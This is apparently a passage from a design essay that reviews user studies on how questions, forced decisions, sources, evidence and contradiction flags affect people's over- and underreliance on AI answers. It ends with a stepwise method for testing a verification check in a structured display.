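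*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared questions of this kind with ordinary causal explanations and with no feedback, as 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Questions made people significantly better at recognizing invalid statements than either alternative, according to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. The questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

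That extra caution will probably take users more time. It could also lead to underreliance if people start to doubt sound reasoning, so a team should test the questions on valid arguments too. A question about logic also doesn't reveal a false premise. Maya could correctly say that a two-year warranty from March 2025 covers February 2026 without noticing that the AI had misread the purchase date.

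It probably matters that the user, rather than the model, has to answer the question. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and then had them repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or challenges to the answer. In 44 of 47 cases, people submitted the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. An "Are you sure?" button that sends the question back to the model may therefore raise users' confidence more than their accuracy.

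### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions make users think before they can continue, for example by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own, or by making them wait for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

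The visual-puzzle experiment suggests how underreliance can arise when people decide first. In 206 cases, a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, the student's final answer was still wrong 38% of the time. The more confident students had been, the less often they switched, from 82% at the lowest confidence level to 36% at the highest. But no group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment can't show how much of this resistance came from deciding first.

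The other drawback of deciding first is the time it takes, which may cancel out the benefit of using AI. It therefore works best when the user can form a judgment quickly. With a structured display, the designer could ask the user to decide about just one important link. For instance, before Maya sees the conclusion, the interface could show her the warranty terms and ask whether they cover drops. This should take less time than working out the whole answer, though it still needs testing.

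### Asking about assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question about an AI's plan. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption in at least one step, by picking a suggested one or writing their own. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

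The group asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and the group asked "what if" questions overlooked the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group asked no questions, so the results don't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It found that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with assumption questions as with none. This may be a coding mistake, because the analysis exactly reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results, as well as the difference between tasks with and without errors. If the analysis was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate feedback, assumption questions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Until the researchers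 clear this up, the questions are worth testing but shouldn't be a default.

The questions seem to have few drawbacks. Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the groups, and the raw results showed no sign of extra underreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, though, one called the assumption questions "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking. Participants rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance and was more mentally demanding than assumption questions alone. A designer who relied on those ratings might add a second question that only makes more work for users.

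### Showing sources and raw evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that helped users with both right and wrong answers. When answers had no explanations, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Across right and wrong AI answers, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more. The sources were also real and relevant. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so broken or irrelevant links could increase overreliance.

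Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by another 6.5 points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. If these differences held in a product that is wrong 10% of the time, the explanation would lead people to accept about six more right answers and one more wrong one for every 100 answers. It would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. In that case, a designer could keep the explanation closed until the user has opened a source.

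People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents available in the interface. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. The task may also have encouraged reading, because people had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

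Explanations again reduced checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts. Because everyone had access to the evidence, we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance. The results do suggest a drawback, since people asked for more research on 27% of the right verdicts.

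Raw evidence can also mislead users about its quality. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Pointing out contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' study, one wrong explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Across the three wrong explanations that contradicted themselves, people still accepted the answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other wrong explanations. These were different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.

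A structured display could place the two statements together and show the calculation: "Claim: more than 67%. From the figures given: 49.5%." The user could check this in a few seconds. Like other automatic checkers, the display would give some false warnings and miss some errors. It could not catch the errors in nine of the 12 wrong explanations, because those explanations were consistent.

### Explaining only when trust is low

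If explanations make people accept more answers, a designer could show them only to users who would otherwise reject correct answers. For example, the interface might show an explanation to someone who has rejected several correct answers, or who confidently gave a different answer before seeing the AI's.

The explanation could persuade a careful user to drop a correct objection, because the software usually can't determine whether its current answer is right. Showing the explanation only to some users could also confuse people who expect it.

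Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more and the explanations less, although both correlations were weak. People with high trust may therefore need the most encouragement to look at evidence. An interface could show them the evidence first and offer explanations to users with low trust. None of these experiments tested either rule, so adopting one without a trial would be unwise.

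### Adding a check to a structured display

A team that already has an argument map or a list of steps can add a check in this order:

1. **Find out whether users can check the answer.** Count how many right and wrong answers they accept with the current display. Then offer some testers a bonus for correct judgments. If they catch many more errors, users are able to check but don't find it worth the effort. If the bonus makes no difference, the display probably lacks something they need.

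2. **Make checking cheaper.** Put the evidence for each important link next to it, and time how long people take to verify the link. For Maya, this means showing the clause about accidental damage beside the arrow to "free repair", not a link to the whole warranty. If this solves the problem, stop here.

3. **Choose where to interrupt.** Suppose a question takes 20 seconds, lowers overreliance from 60% to 40% and raises underreliance from 5% to 8%. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, asking it every time prevents 10 wrong acceptances. It also causes about 29 extra rejections of right answers and takes 5.6 hours. Now suppose the team can pick out 200 answers with weak links that include 35 of the errors. At the same rates, asking only about those prevents 7 wrong acceptances, causes 5 extra rejections and takes 67 minutes.

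4. **Write one question that the evidence can answer.** Ask about a specific link or assumption, such as "Does this clause cover a dropped laptop?", and let the user answer before the explanation appears. Include "I can't tell" as an option, so that people don't have to guess. Don't add a second question unless testing shows that it helps.

5. **Test the question against a pause.** Give one group the display with the question, another the same display without it, and a third a pause of the same length. If the pause works as well as the question, people needed time more than guidance. As with automatic flags, include some errors that the question doesn't point to.

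6. **Compare the benefit with the cost.** Record overreliance, underreliance, time, annoyance and confidence in the wrong answers that people accept. Recalculate the results for the error rate of the real product, and decide how many extra rejections and how much time each prevented error is worth.

7. **Repeat the test after several weeks of use.** If people now answer the question in two seconds without opening the evidence, it has become one more button to click. Ask it less often or remove it, and test again whenever the underlying model changes.
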